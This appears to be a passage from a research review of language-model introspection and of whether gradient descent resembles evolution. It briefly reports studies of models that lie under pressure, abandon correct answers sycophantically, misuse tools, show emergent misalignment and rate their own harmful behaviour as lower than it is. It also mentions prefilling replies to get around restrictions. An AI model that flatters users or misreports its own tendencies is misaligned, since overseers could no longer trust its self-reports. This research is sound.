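Model B can earn the same by answering only the football questions, so no description that treats the two models alike can give both of them their best policy. Copying human answers would not teach a model its best policy either, because a person's "I don't know" depends on what that person knows. However, model A could also earn 0.40 points with a simple habit of declining football questions. Researchers have to test it on new subjects to find out whether it has learned something more general about its own knowledge.

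A model can learn to make many correct statements about itself by imitation, which is easier than learning a self-model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) notes that a model may accurately call itself a transformer because it was trained to say so, without examining its own architecture. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, triggers the voice in which models refer to themselves as AI. Adding a single direction to a model's internal activity had the same effect without the template.

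None of the experiments below measures consciousness. Lindsey explains that on some theories, consciousness requires a representation of one's own mental states, while on others it is tied to biology and such representations might be irrelevant. A correct report about an internal state does not show which theory is right, or whether any experience accompanies the report.

### Knowing which questions it can answer

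When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, for example, 70% of them are right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. This is only weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the answer's letter is a next token and cross-entropy already rewards calibrated next-token predictions. Calibration became much worse when the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", so that the model could no longer just compare concrete answers.

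They then trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. For each trivia question, a model produced 30 answers, and the share that were right was the target. The table gives results for a model with 52 billion weights. Each score is the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher estimate than one it usually can't, so guessing would score 0.5.

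| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia taught the model something about its ability in other subjects. Its estimates of how likely it was to answer correctly also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer. But outside trivia these estimates were often badly wrong, mostly too low.

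A model could also score highly by recognising which questions are generally hard. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had trained on different text. Each predicted its own knowledge only slightly better than the other's, so much of what the models learned may have been about the questions.

Even a model that really knows its limits may not be examining what it knows. Lindsey cites a case study of a model in which the mechanism for recognising familiar names seemed to work separately from those that retrieve facts about the person. Such a model could correctly decline to answer because a name is unfamiliar, without first searching for the facts.

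### Predicting its own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, looked for facts about a model that another model could not learn from the same data. In one task, the model has to say what the second character of its response would be if someone asked it to complete "Near the summits of Mount". The correct answer is "u" for a model that would continue with "Fuji" and "v" for one that would continue with "Everest", so knowing how AI models usually behave doesn't help much.

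The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 such questions about its own behaviour, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama. They also repeated the experiment with the two models' roles swapped. The table gives accuracy on kinds of prompts left out of training.

| Model making the prediction | Llama's behaviour | GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
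| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama barely improved after the first 10,000 examples, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain it either.

The models also learned something about how likely their different answers were, although the training examples gave only the most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should predict "a" as the second character with a probability of 70%. On a test of this kind, training reduced Llama's average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. When Llama was trained on GPT-4o's behaviour instead, its average error in predicting GPT-4o was 21.3 points.

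In another experiment, the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on a different model's answers, without giving it any new questions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by internally computing the start of its response, then working out the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a long text cannot be computed in one pass through the network. It would also mean that the model needs no stored description of itself, because its ordinary weights already determine the answer. The advantage did not extend to every short task. When predicting whether Llama would change an answer under pressure from a user, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o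 76.5%.

Similarity between models complicates the comparison, because two models that behave alike will predict each other well, and every model is most like itself. To control for this, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models without any fine-tuning, some of which differed only in their random starting weights. For each minimal pair, they measured a model's direct preference, which is the usual difference in log-probability between the two sentences. They also measured its stated preference, which is the same difference between the two possible answers to a prompt such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model has access to its own grammatical knowledge, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than those of a near-identical model. Song and colleagues found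 no such advantage on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to test it. Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but agreement between them was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking a chatbot about grammar, as Johnsen did, can therefore give different results from measuring the probabilities it uses to write.

This weakens the case for introspection but doesn't refute the earlier result, because Llama and GPT-4o had been trained for the task and these models had not. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a newer test that did include training. Two models with 8 billion weights were each trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and the other model's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Model size may matter, since GPT-3.5, the weakest model Binder and colleagues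 tested, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

A more useful test would be whether a model can predict behaviour that people care about. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) with nine evaluations, including lying under pressure and misusing tools. For sycophancy, for example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each school subject when a user objects. The model then had to predict these rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behaviour and 0 means no relation.

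| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking models about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than asking them about AI in general, as we would expect from imitation. When several other models saw the exact questions and answered about themselves, the average of their answers predicted the target model better (0.35) than its own answers did. The word "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, with models putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent. The newest models in the study were no better at recognising which tendencies were their own.

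A weak result on a test of self-knowledge means little if all models behave alike, because then a model has nothing specific to itself to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in their test of academic ability is specific to one model, compared with about 97% in tests of whether agents break company policy. The agent tests left the most room for self-knowledge, but they also required models to forecast a long interaction from its opening, so the models' failure there could reflect poor forecasting rather than poor self-knowledge.

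*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more positive, finding on its own benchmark that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies without explicit training, though the ability does not readily transfer between tasks. The two findings are compatible if a model can work out what it is about to write but has no summary of how it behaves across many situations.

### Describing a trained habit

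Models may report a habit more easily if training added it recently. Lindsey summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices and then asked them to describe their attitude to risk. The models called themselves risk-seeking. In the same study, models fine-tuned to write insecure code described their code as insecure. The training examples showed these behaviours without describing them, so the models had not simply memorised the descriptions.

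An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues makes imitation an even less likely explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options by giving each feature a randomly generated weight. The models reported these weights accurately without seeing the choices they had made. Since the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from general descriptions of AI systems.

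It is less clear how the models do this. Wang and colleagues found that models could also describe a taste for risk when training had changed only one vector added to their activity. Lindsey takes this as a sign that an introspective mechanism contributes. But a vector that pushes a model towards risk could make both the risky choice and the word "risk-seeking" more likely, without either depending on the other. That explanation works less well for reports of several numerical weights.

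A model's self-descriptions can also change with its behaviour. Fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data sometimes makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that such models rate themselves as more harmful, and that the ratings move back after further training restores good behaviour. The effect was clear in models fine-tuned on trivia but weaker in those fine-tuned on code.

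These studies involve large changes that a word or a few numbers can describe, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked models for finer distinctions between situations. They also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing what they had been like before the fine-tuning.

### Reporting a concept placed in its activity

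A model's report about its current internal state is hard to check, because nobody knows in advance what the state is. Lindsey avoided this problem by creating the state. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words, which gave a vector for "bread". In a separate conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activity.

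A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought and named the right concept before that word had appeared elsewhere in its answer. Otherwise, it could have inferred the concept from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials across 50 concepts when the concept was injected about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Without an injection, none of the released models reported a thought in 100 trials. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

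In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind, forced the answer to be "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into its activity from before the forced answer, it more often said it had meant the word. Injecting the concept after the answer had no such effect. The model therefore seems to use a record of what it was about to say, rather than only rereading the text. Post-training could reward this because users sometimes write the start of a reply themselves to get around a model's restrictions.

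The success rate is low, and the model's descriptions of how the injected thought felt may be invented. Lindsey also did not show directly that the model represents its own state rather than only reacting to it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned what the models were detecting. An injection makes the model's state unusual, so a model could report an injection when it had only detected something odd. To separate these possibilities, the team added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but injected nothing into its activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced the original pattern, with few false alarms, but they often labelled these prompts as injections too. When the team offered "manipulation of the text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injection.

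Singh and colleagues did not have access to the internal activity of the Claude models, so the result may not apply to those models. The researchers also found a simpler problem with experiments that ask models to predict labels computed from their own activity. Small classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, so the models did not need access to their internal states to make the predictions.

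*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to unusual activity in many different directions. They suppress later features that otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the injected concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The detection mechanism fits Singh and colleagues' account, because a detector of unusual activity would be enough to produce the model's report of an injection.

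Detection also depends on the kind of change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found that none of eight open models did better than chance at saying whether someone had altered their computation. The study altered individual attention heads and features as well as the main stream of activity, and compared the models' answers with the answers they gave after random changes of similar impact. The models contained information about the changes internally, but their answers did not reflect it.

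### Which stage of training does it come from?

The answer depends on what the model has to report. Pretrained models fail to detect injected concepts, even though they sometimes report one. The pretrained version of Gemma reported a thought on 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with a moderate-strength injection and on 42.3% of trials without one. Lindsey likewise found no pretrained model whose correct detections outnumbered its false alarms.

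*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses public snapshots of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of training to locate the change. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

| Training | Detections minus false alarms (percentage points) |
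|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (released model) | −11.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO (released model) | +9.8 |
| The researchers' own DPO on the fine-tuned model | +14.4 |
| More supervised training, on only the better answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with the pairs reversed | −21.8 |

Training on the better answers alone did not produce the ability, so the comparison with worse answers seems to matter. The subject of the answers mattered less. DPO worked to some extent with pairs from any one subject area, and it still worked when the researchers left any one area out, so the models probably did not learn detection by copying particular statements about AI. These results do not explain why comparing answers should teach a model to notice injections, which never occur in training.

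During post-training, models also begin to respond differently to their own text than to other models' text. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of next-token predictions, which is low when a model is confident. Each of five assistants was more confident when reading its own replies than when reading another model's replies to the same prompts. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference. In OLMo 3 32B, the difference first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After DPO, it also appeared outside the assistant's turn, and reinforcement learning widened it.

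This goes against the simplest version of the argument that a model must train on its own outputs to recognise them, because neither supervised fine-tuning nor DPO requires the model to write the training answers. The recognition may also be simple. Text that a model wrote contains few tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and this makes its next predictions more confident. G. and Lindsey found a weaker form of this link in the pretrained model. They also found that a model uses a different mechanism when it explicitly says whether it wrote a reply.

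Models learn to locate a disturbance earlier in training. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight models two sentences, disturbed their activations on one by adding random noise or randomly removing some values, and asked which sentence was affected. At suitable strengths of disturbance, all eight models reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%. They could still answer simple questions about the sentences, so they were not just choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question. The pretrained version of OLMo 3.1 32B already did better than chance, and the versions from every later training stage exceeded 95%.

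In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tracked this ability through the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B. They added a vector to one of nine sentences and compared the model's answer about which sentence it was with the answer from a linear probe on the model's activity. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Stage | Probe | Model's own answer |
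|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model, before post-training | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe scored 37.2% even before training, when the model's weights were random. The architecture itself carries a trace of the disturbance to later positions, and the model learns to connect that trace with the question. The result also depends heavily on where the disturbance occurs. When Rubin and colleagues injected the vector six layers later, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence that a model can report other parts of its computation, such as its reasons for an answer.

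Post-training can hide an ability as well as create one. Training assistants to refuse some requests may also teach them to deny having internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the direction of activity associated with refusal in Gemma raised detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Researchers can also train the ability directly. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with only 7 billion weights learned to name injected concepts, including ones absent from its training. But Singh and colleagues point out that such training may give a model a mechanism for that one task without revealing any general capacity it already had.

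## Is gradient descent a form of evolution?

Gradient descent formed the representations described so far without anyone designing them. Natural selection also produces intricate structures without a designer, and several writers conclude that training a network is a kind of evolution. Natural selection needs individuals that differ, differences that affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring that resemble their parents. Computer scientists have long used a similar process, called neuroevolution, to train networks by changing weights at random and keeping the changes that help. In its simplest form, neuroevolution is gradient descent with added noise.

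### Mutations that follow the gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a single network that repeats three steps:

1. Add a random number to every weight. The numbers are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.
2. Calculate ΔU, the resulting change in the loss.
3. If the loss has not risen, keep the new weights. If it has, keep them with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise return to the old ones.

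Physicists call the third step the Metropolis rule. Under this rule, the network keeps every mutation when β is zero, and keeps fewer of the harmful ones as β grows.

The procedure never computes a gradient, but one appears when we work out the average step. For small mutations, ΔU is approximately the sum of each weight's mutation εⱼ times its gradient gⱼ. A mutation that lowers the loss always survives, and a harmful one survives with a probability of about 1 − βΔU. If every mutation survived, the average step would be zero, because increases and decreases are equally likely. The average movement therefore comes entirely from the harmful mutations that the network rejects:

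average change in weight i = −β × (contribution of harmful mutations to the average of εᵢΔU)

Over all mutations, the average of εᵢΔU is σ²gᵢ. Each harmful mutation has an equally likely mirror image, with every sign reversed, that lowers the loss by the same amount. Both have the same value of εᵢΔU, so the harmful ones contribute half the total:

average change in weight i = −(βσ²/2) × gᵢ

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

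In an earlier example, one step of gradient descent moved a weight with a gradient of 0.2 from 0.50 to 0.48. With σ = 0.01 and β = 100, the learning rate is 0.005 and the average mutation lowers the weight by 0.001, so after 20 mutations the weight is 0.48 on average. But each mutation also moves the weight at random by about 0.01, which adds up to about 0.045 over 20 mutations. A single run could easily end above 0.50, and only the average of many runs would be close to 0.48.

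In the strictest version, the network keeps a mutation only if the loss does not rise. The average change is then

−(σ/√(2π)) × gᵢ/|g|

where |g| is the length of the whole gradient. This is a normalised form of gradient descent. The average step still points down the gradient, but its length is always 0.4σ, however steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict version on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, which learned to reproduce a sine curve. Individual runs with small mutations scattered around the result of gradient descent, and the average of 100 runs almost coincided with it. With larger mutations, the results no longer matched gradient descent, although networks could still learn until the mutations became very large. The proof does not depend on the architecture, so it would also cover a transformer, but it doesn't establish how small the mutations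 would have to be.

The equivalence applies to a single line of descent with small mutations, but not to populations whose members exchange information or to mutations that change a network's wiring. It also does not cover recombination, in which a child combines genes from two parents, because the child can differ greatly from both. For example, if two networks have the same hidden units in a different order, a child that takes half its units from each could have some of them twice and lack others.

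### One equation for birds and networks

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes a broader comparison. The Price equation comes from evolutionary biology and describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Frank rewrites it as

change = metric × force + bias + noise

Suppose that half the birds in a population have beaks 9 mm long and half have beaks 11 mm long, and that the long-beaked birds leave three times as many offspring. The short-beaked birds then leave 0.5 times the average number of offspring, and the long-beaked birds leave 1.5 times the average. If the offspring resemble their parents, the average beak grows from 10 mm to 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 11 = 10.5 mm.

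The force is the slope of reproductive success against beak length, which is 1 over 2 mm, or 0.5 per mm. The metric is the variance of beak length, which is 1 mm². Multiplying the two gives the change of 0.5 mm. Bias covers changes that don't come from selection, such as when better food gives every chick a slightly longer beak than its parents had. Noise covers changes due to chance.

In SGD, the force is the negative gradient, the metric is the learning rate, and the noise comes from the random choice of training examples. Some optimisers, such as Adam, also rescale the step for each weight, which changes the metric, and carry over some movement from earlier steps, which counts as bias.

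Frank states that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis". It is a way of dividing any change into parts, so no experiment could contradict it. We can divide every journey into a northward and an eastward part, but that doesn't make all journeys alike. Similarly, natural selection and SGD both fit the law, but this is no evidence that they work in the same way.

The equation still helps show where the two differ. In a population, the metric is the variation that exists at the time. If every bird had a 10 mm beak, the variance would be zero, and selection could not lengthen beaks even if longer ones would be useful. Gradient descent needs no variation among networks, because it computes how a change would affect the loss without trying it out. Frank places SGD partway towards population methods because it averages gradients over a batch, although the members of a batch are training examples,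 not competing learners.

### How little of a random mutation helps

Mutation is equivalent to gradient descent in direction, but not in speed. A mutation of N weights is a step in a random direction in N dimensions. The cosine of the angle between that step and the gradient, which measures how well they align, is typically about 1/√N. This is 0.1 for 100 weights and about 0.00003 for a billion, so almost all of a billion-weight mutation is perpendicular to the gradient. In the strict procedure above, such a mutation has a typical length of about 31,600σ, but the average progress along the gradient is only 0.4σ. Backpropagation, by contrast, gives each weight its own correction.

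Evolution strategies make better use of mutations by combining many of them. They create a population of randomly altered copies of a network, score each copy, and then shift the original weights by an average of the mutations, weighted by score. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how closely this average matches the true gradient. If the score changes linearly over the range of the mutations, and each mutation is tried with both signs, then

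average squared error / squared length of the gradient = (N + 1)/P

where P is the number of random directions. A single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a size found in current language models, has N = 16.8 million. It would take about 16.8 million directions to bring the error down to the length of the gradient itself. With a billion weights and only 30 directions, the error is about √(10⁹/30) ≈ 5,800 times as long as the gradient. An update with so much noise looks useless, yet researchers have used populations of this size to improve language models.

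### Evolution strategies on language models

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues showed that evolution strategies could compete with reinforcement learning in games and control tasks. For years, researchers applied them only to networks with at most a few million weights and generally assumed that billions would be too many. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used a population of 30 to fine-tune all the weights of seven language models, the largest of which had 8 billion.

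The models practised Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, they can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Average accuracy rose from 7.7% to 44.1% with the evolution strategy but reached only 29.1% with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that computes gradients.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two of the same models and got a different result. The table gives accuracy on Countdown.

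| Model | Evolution strategy, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategy, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The studies differ most in their GRPO scores, so the large advantage in the first study probably owed much to how GRPO was set up there. Abdi and colleagues also tested three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO did better in seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by about 4 percentage points or less. They describe the evolution strategy as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO for both models, but the gap was 22 points for Llama on Countdown.

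Even so, it is surprising that the evolution strategy comes close. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that the method can keep improving a model when the mutated copies are no better than the original, and when the noise in the update is orders of magnitude larger than the signal. The noise must be small enough that it does not lower the score much through curvature, the bending of the score surface that makes large steps in any direction harmful.

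Mutated copies that score worse than the original can still show how to improve it. Suppose the original scores 50. A mutation in one direction gains 1 point from the slope and loses 3 to curvature, so that copy scores 48. The opposite mutation loses 1 point to the slope and 3 to curvature, so that copy scores 46. The first copy scores higher than the second, so its direction is uphill. The loss from curvature shrinks with the square of the step, so a step one-tenth as long in that direction gains 0.1 and loses 0.03, for a score of 50.07.

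Despite its name, an evolution strategy is closer to approximate gradient descent than to natural selection. Natural selection works through variants that survive and reproduce, whereas an evolution strategy discards every mutated copy after using its score to estimate a direction. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of problems, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights d grows, provided that the mutations shrink faster than 1/√d.

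The approximation has limits. To save computation, Sarkar and colleagues build each mutation of a weight matrix from two thin matrices, which restricts the forms it can take. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a case in which such mutations, when large, push the weights away from the best solution on average. Still, the method works well in practice. With Kaya and Hashemi's improved version, a model with 14 billion weights was 7.9 points more accurate on school mathematics problems than with the earlier version, for the same running time.

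The noise has a lasting effect on the weights. After 500 steps on Countdown, the weights of Abdi and colleagues' Qwen model had moved about 1,000 times as far with the evolution strategy as with GRPO. The evolution strategy changed most of the weights, while GRPO left about 95% of them almost unchanged. As training with the evolution strategy continued long after the gains on Countdown had stopped, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by about 10% from its best level, while it stayed stable with GRPO.

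We would expect that much drift from updates that consist mostly of sideways movement, but the link with forgetting is less certain. Abdi and colleagues measured forgetting with one model and one older task. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that evolution strategies move weights much further than GRPO, but reports that large drift does not necessarily cause severe forgetting. Ignoring the smaller weight changes largely preserved performance on the new task, so many of them may be harmless noise. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares the two methods on a model with 4 billion weights, and its title describes a similar contrast.

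### Starting from random weights

All of these models had learned language by gradient descent before the evolution strategy began. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* suggests that helpful mutations are more common around pretrained weights, especially in larger models, which would explain why small populations are enough. Researchers have to start from random weights to find out whether mutation could discover grammar or meaning by itself.

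Sarkar and colleagues did this with a small recurrent network that predicts text one character at a time. All its weights are whole numbers, so ordinary gradient descent cannot train it directly. They varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 copies. The largest population reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, and a population of 2 did much worse than the larger ones. For comparison, they used SGD to train a transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, on the same amount of text per step, and it reached 3.58.

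This shows that a language model can learn something from random mutations alone, but the comparison is narrow. The two networks had different architectures, and the largest population used about 180 times as much computing time as the transformer. Both losses are also poor. In the compression test described earlier, even gzip needed only about 2.6 bits per byte for English Wikipedia, although the texts differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A network at 3.40 bits predicts text much worse than the models in which researchers have found circuits for agreement.

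Evolution strategies are more promising where gradients are hard to obtain. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used one to train self-knowledge, scoring how a model's answer to a question fits with its separate answer about whether it knows. Such a score is awkward to use in standard gradient training, which works on individual examples, but an evolution strategy needs only the final score for each copy of the model.

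### Is training evolution rather than learning?

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro go further than a mathematical comparison and propose giving up the word "learning" for the training of language models. They separate three processes that they think the debate about grammar has confused:

- Maturation is the unfolding of an inborn language faculty once a child hears speech.
- Learning is gradual accumulation that depends entirely on exposure.
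- Evolution is "blind variation and environmental selection operating over populations across generations".

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro place training in the third group. They treat the space of all possible weight settings as the population, each gradient step as a small mutation, and prediction error as what determines survival. They also count language models as Darwinian in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ranking of creatures by how they acquire competence. Darwinian creatures have behaviour that selection has fixed over generations, Skinnerian creatures learn from rewards within a lifetime, Popperian creatures can test actions in their imagination, and Gregorian creatures use tools such as language.

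Gradient descent doesn't fit their own definition of evolution. Variation is blind if it arises without regard to whether it will help, but backpropagation computes each step from the error in order to reduce it. Sampling a batch adds randomness, but only around a computed direction. The random starting weights are blind variation, but training usually starts from one set rather than selecting among several. The possible weight settings are not a population either, because settings that no network ever has cannot compete or leave offspring. Ordinary training also lacks selection, since it keeps every step, even one that raises the loss.

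They could cite Whitelam and colleagues, since blind mutation with selection leads on average to the same result as gradient descent. But processes with the same average result can work differently, and this thesis is about the process. Blind variation also occurs outside evolution. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), an online discussion, one commenter compares gradient descent to the way the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. The bacterium tumbles into a random direction, then swims for longer if food is increasing. Nobody would call this evolution, because it is trial and error within one bacterium's life.

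The argument from scale is also weak. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro estimate that a person would need about 2,855 years of nonstop reading to get through GPT-3's training text, and they suggest that training involves more generations than the whole history of life. But reading a lot of text is not the same as going through many generations. If each training step counted as a generation, the Pythia models would have gone through 143,000. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through that many in under six years.

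Training fits their definition of learning better, because it is gradual and depends on exposure to text. Reinforcement learning fits especially well because it works through rewards, as learning does in Dennett's Skinnerian creatures, but they compare it to sexual selection instead.

Their main conclusion, that language models are no evidence about how children acquire language, does not follow from calling training evolution rather than learning. A model is evidence about children to the extent that its data and starting biases resemble a child's. Most language models are trained on far more words than a child hears, whatever we call the training. Small models trained on transcribed speech are more relevant because their data is closer to a child's, though they still lack a child's senses and social life.

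If training has given a model something like an inborn grammar, the trained model should learn a new human language from little data and have trouble with an artificial language that breaks the rules all human languages share. The experiments on impossible languages described earlier mostly trained models from scratch, so they show which languages an untrained architecture can learn easily. Testing the prediction would require teaching impossible languages to a model already trained on other languages.

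### What genes can pass on

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* also compares gradient descent to evolution, and it compares what a person learns in a lifetime to in-context learning. In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Pretraining and evolution are both slow, need vast amounts of experience, and can lose old abilities while gaining new ones. People and prompted models can both learn from a few examples.

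Buckman concedes that the comparison fails on size. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which carry at most 2 bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much. The human brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome is too small to list the strength of each one. It can specify types of cell and rules for how cells connect and how those connections change with experience, while gradient descent sets every weight of the finished model.

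CuriousApe11 therefore proposes that the closest thing to natural selection in AI is the work of engineers who try many architectures and optimisers and keep the ones that train well. On this view, natural selection shapes an architecture, its starting state and a rule for learning, while gradient descent is itself a rule for learning. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who replied, agrees that evolution mostly designs an algorithm that learns within a lifetime, but adds that others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, give such learning a smaller role.

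Researchers have simulated this arrangement by putting gradient descent inside a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds networks from the best of each generation. Every network trained on a table of items and their properties, much like the one with the canary and the salmon, and the program then scored each network on what it had learned. The best networks became parents. Their offspring inherited the weights the parents had before training, with small mutations, so, like children, they did not inherit what their parents had learned.

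After 4,000 generations, newborn networks were no better at the task than those in the first generation. But they needed only 148 passes through the data to learn it, compared with 1,597 for networks without this ancestry. Selection had made the networks learn faster without building in the answers. Biologists call the influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect.

Achieving that saving took a lot of training, because each line of descent included 400,000 passes, 100 in each generation. Every generation and the final test also used the same table, so the networks may have become quick at learning that table rather than at learning in general. Each network inherited all its starting weights directly, so they didn't have to be compressed into anything as small as a genome.

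## Would another search find the same abstractions, or better ones?

Gradient descent and selection on small mutations both improve a network gradually, and on average they move its weights in the same direction. Two other searches work differently. One draws all the weights at random until a network happens to fit the training data. Because this involves no gradual improvement, researchers can use it to test how much of a network's success on new data comes from gradient descent. The other breeds networks with no fixed goal, and has produced some with a far tidier internal structure than networks trained by gradient descent to give the same output.

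### Drawing weights until they fit

A method called Guess and Check trains a network by drawing all its weights at random, and redrawing them until the network gets every training example right. Each draw is independent, so the method adds no bias toward any particular network among those that fit. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks found this way did about as well on new examples as networks trained by SGD.

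They explained the result with what they called the volume hypothesis. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) defines the volume of a group of weight settings as the probability that a randomly drawn network has one of those settings, given that it fits the training data. The hypothesis is that settings that generalise well have much more volume than settings that don't. If so, gradient descent is mainly a fast way to reach a solution, and almost any other way of finding one would also lead to a network that generalises.

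Even before training, a single unit is more likely to compute some functions than others. Suppose it has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs "yes" when b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. There are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four input combinations, and they are not equally likely if we draw b, w₁ and w₂ uniformly between −1 and 1.

| Rule | Number of such rules | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
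| The answer is always the same | 2 | 8.3% |
| The answer depends on one input only | 4 | 8.3% |
| One combination gets a different answer from the other three | 8 | 6.25% |
| The answer depends on whether the inputs match | 2 | 0% |

The six simplest rules are the most likely, and the unit can't compute the last two at all. In 2019, Valle-Pérez and colleagues observed that deep networks were biased towards simple functions regardless of the training method.

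### Why a small solution takes up so much space

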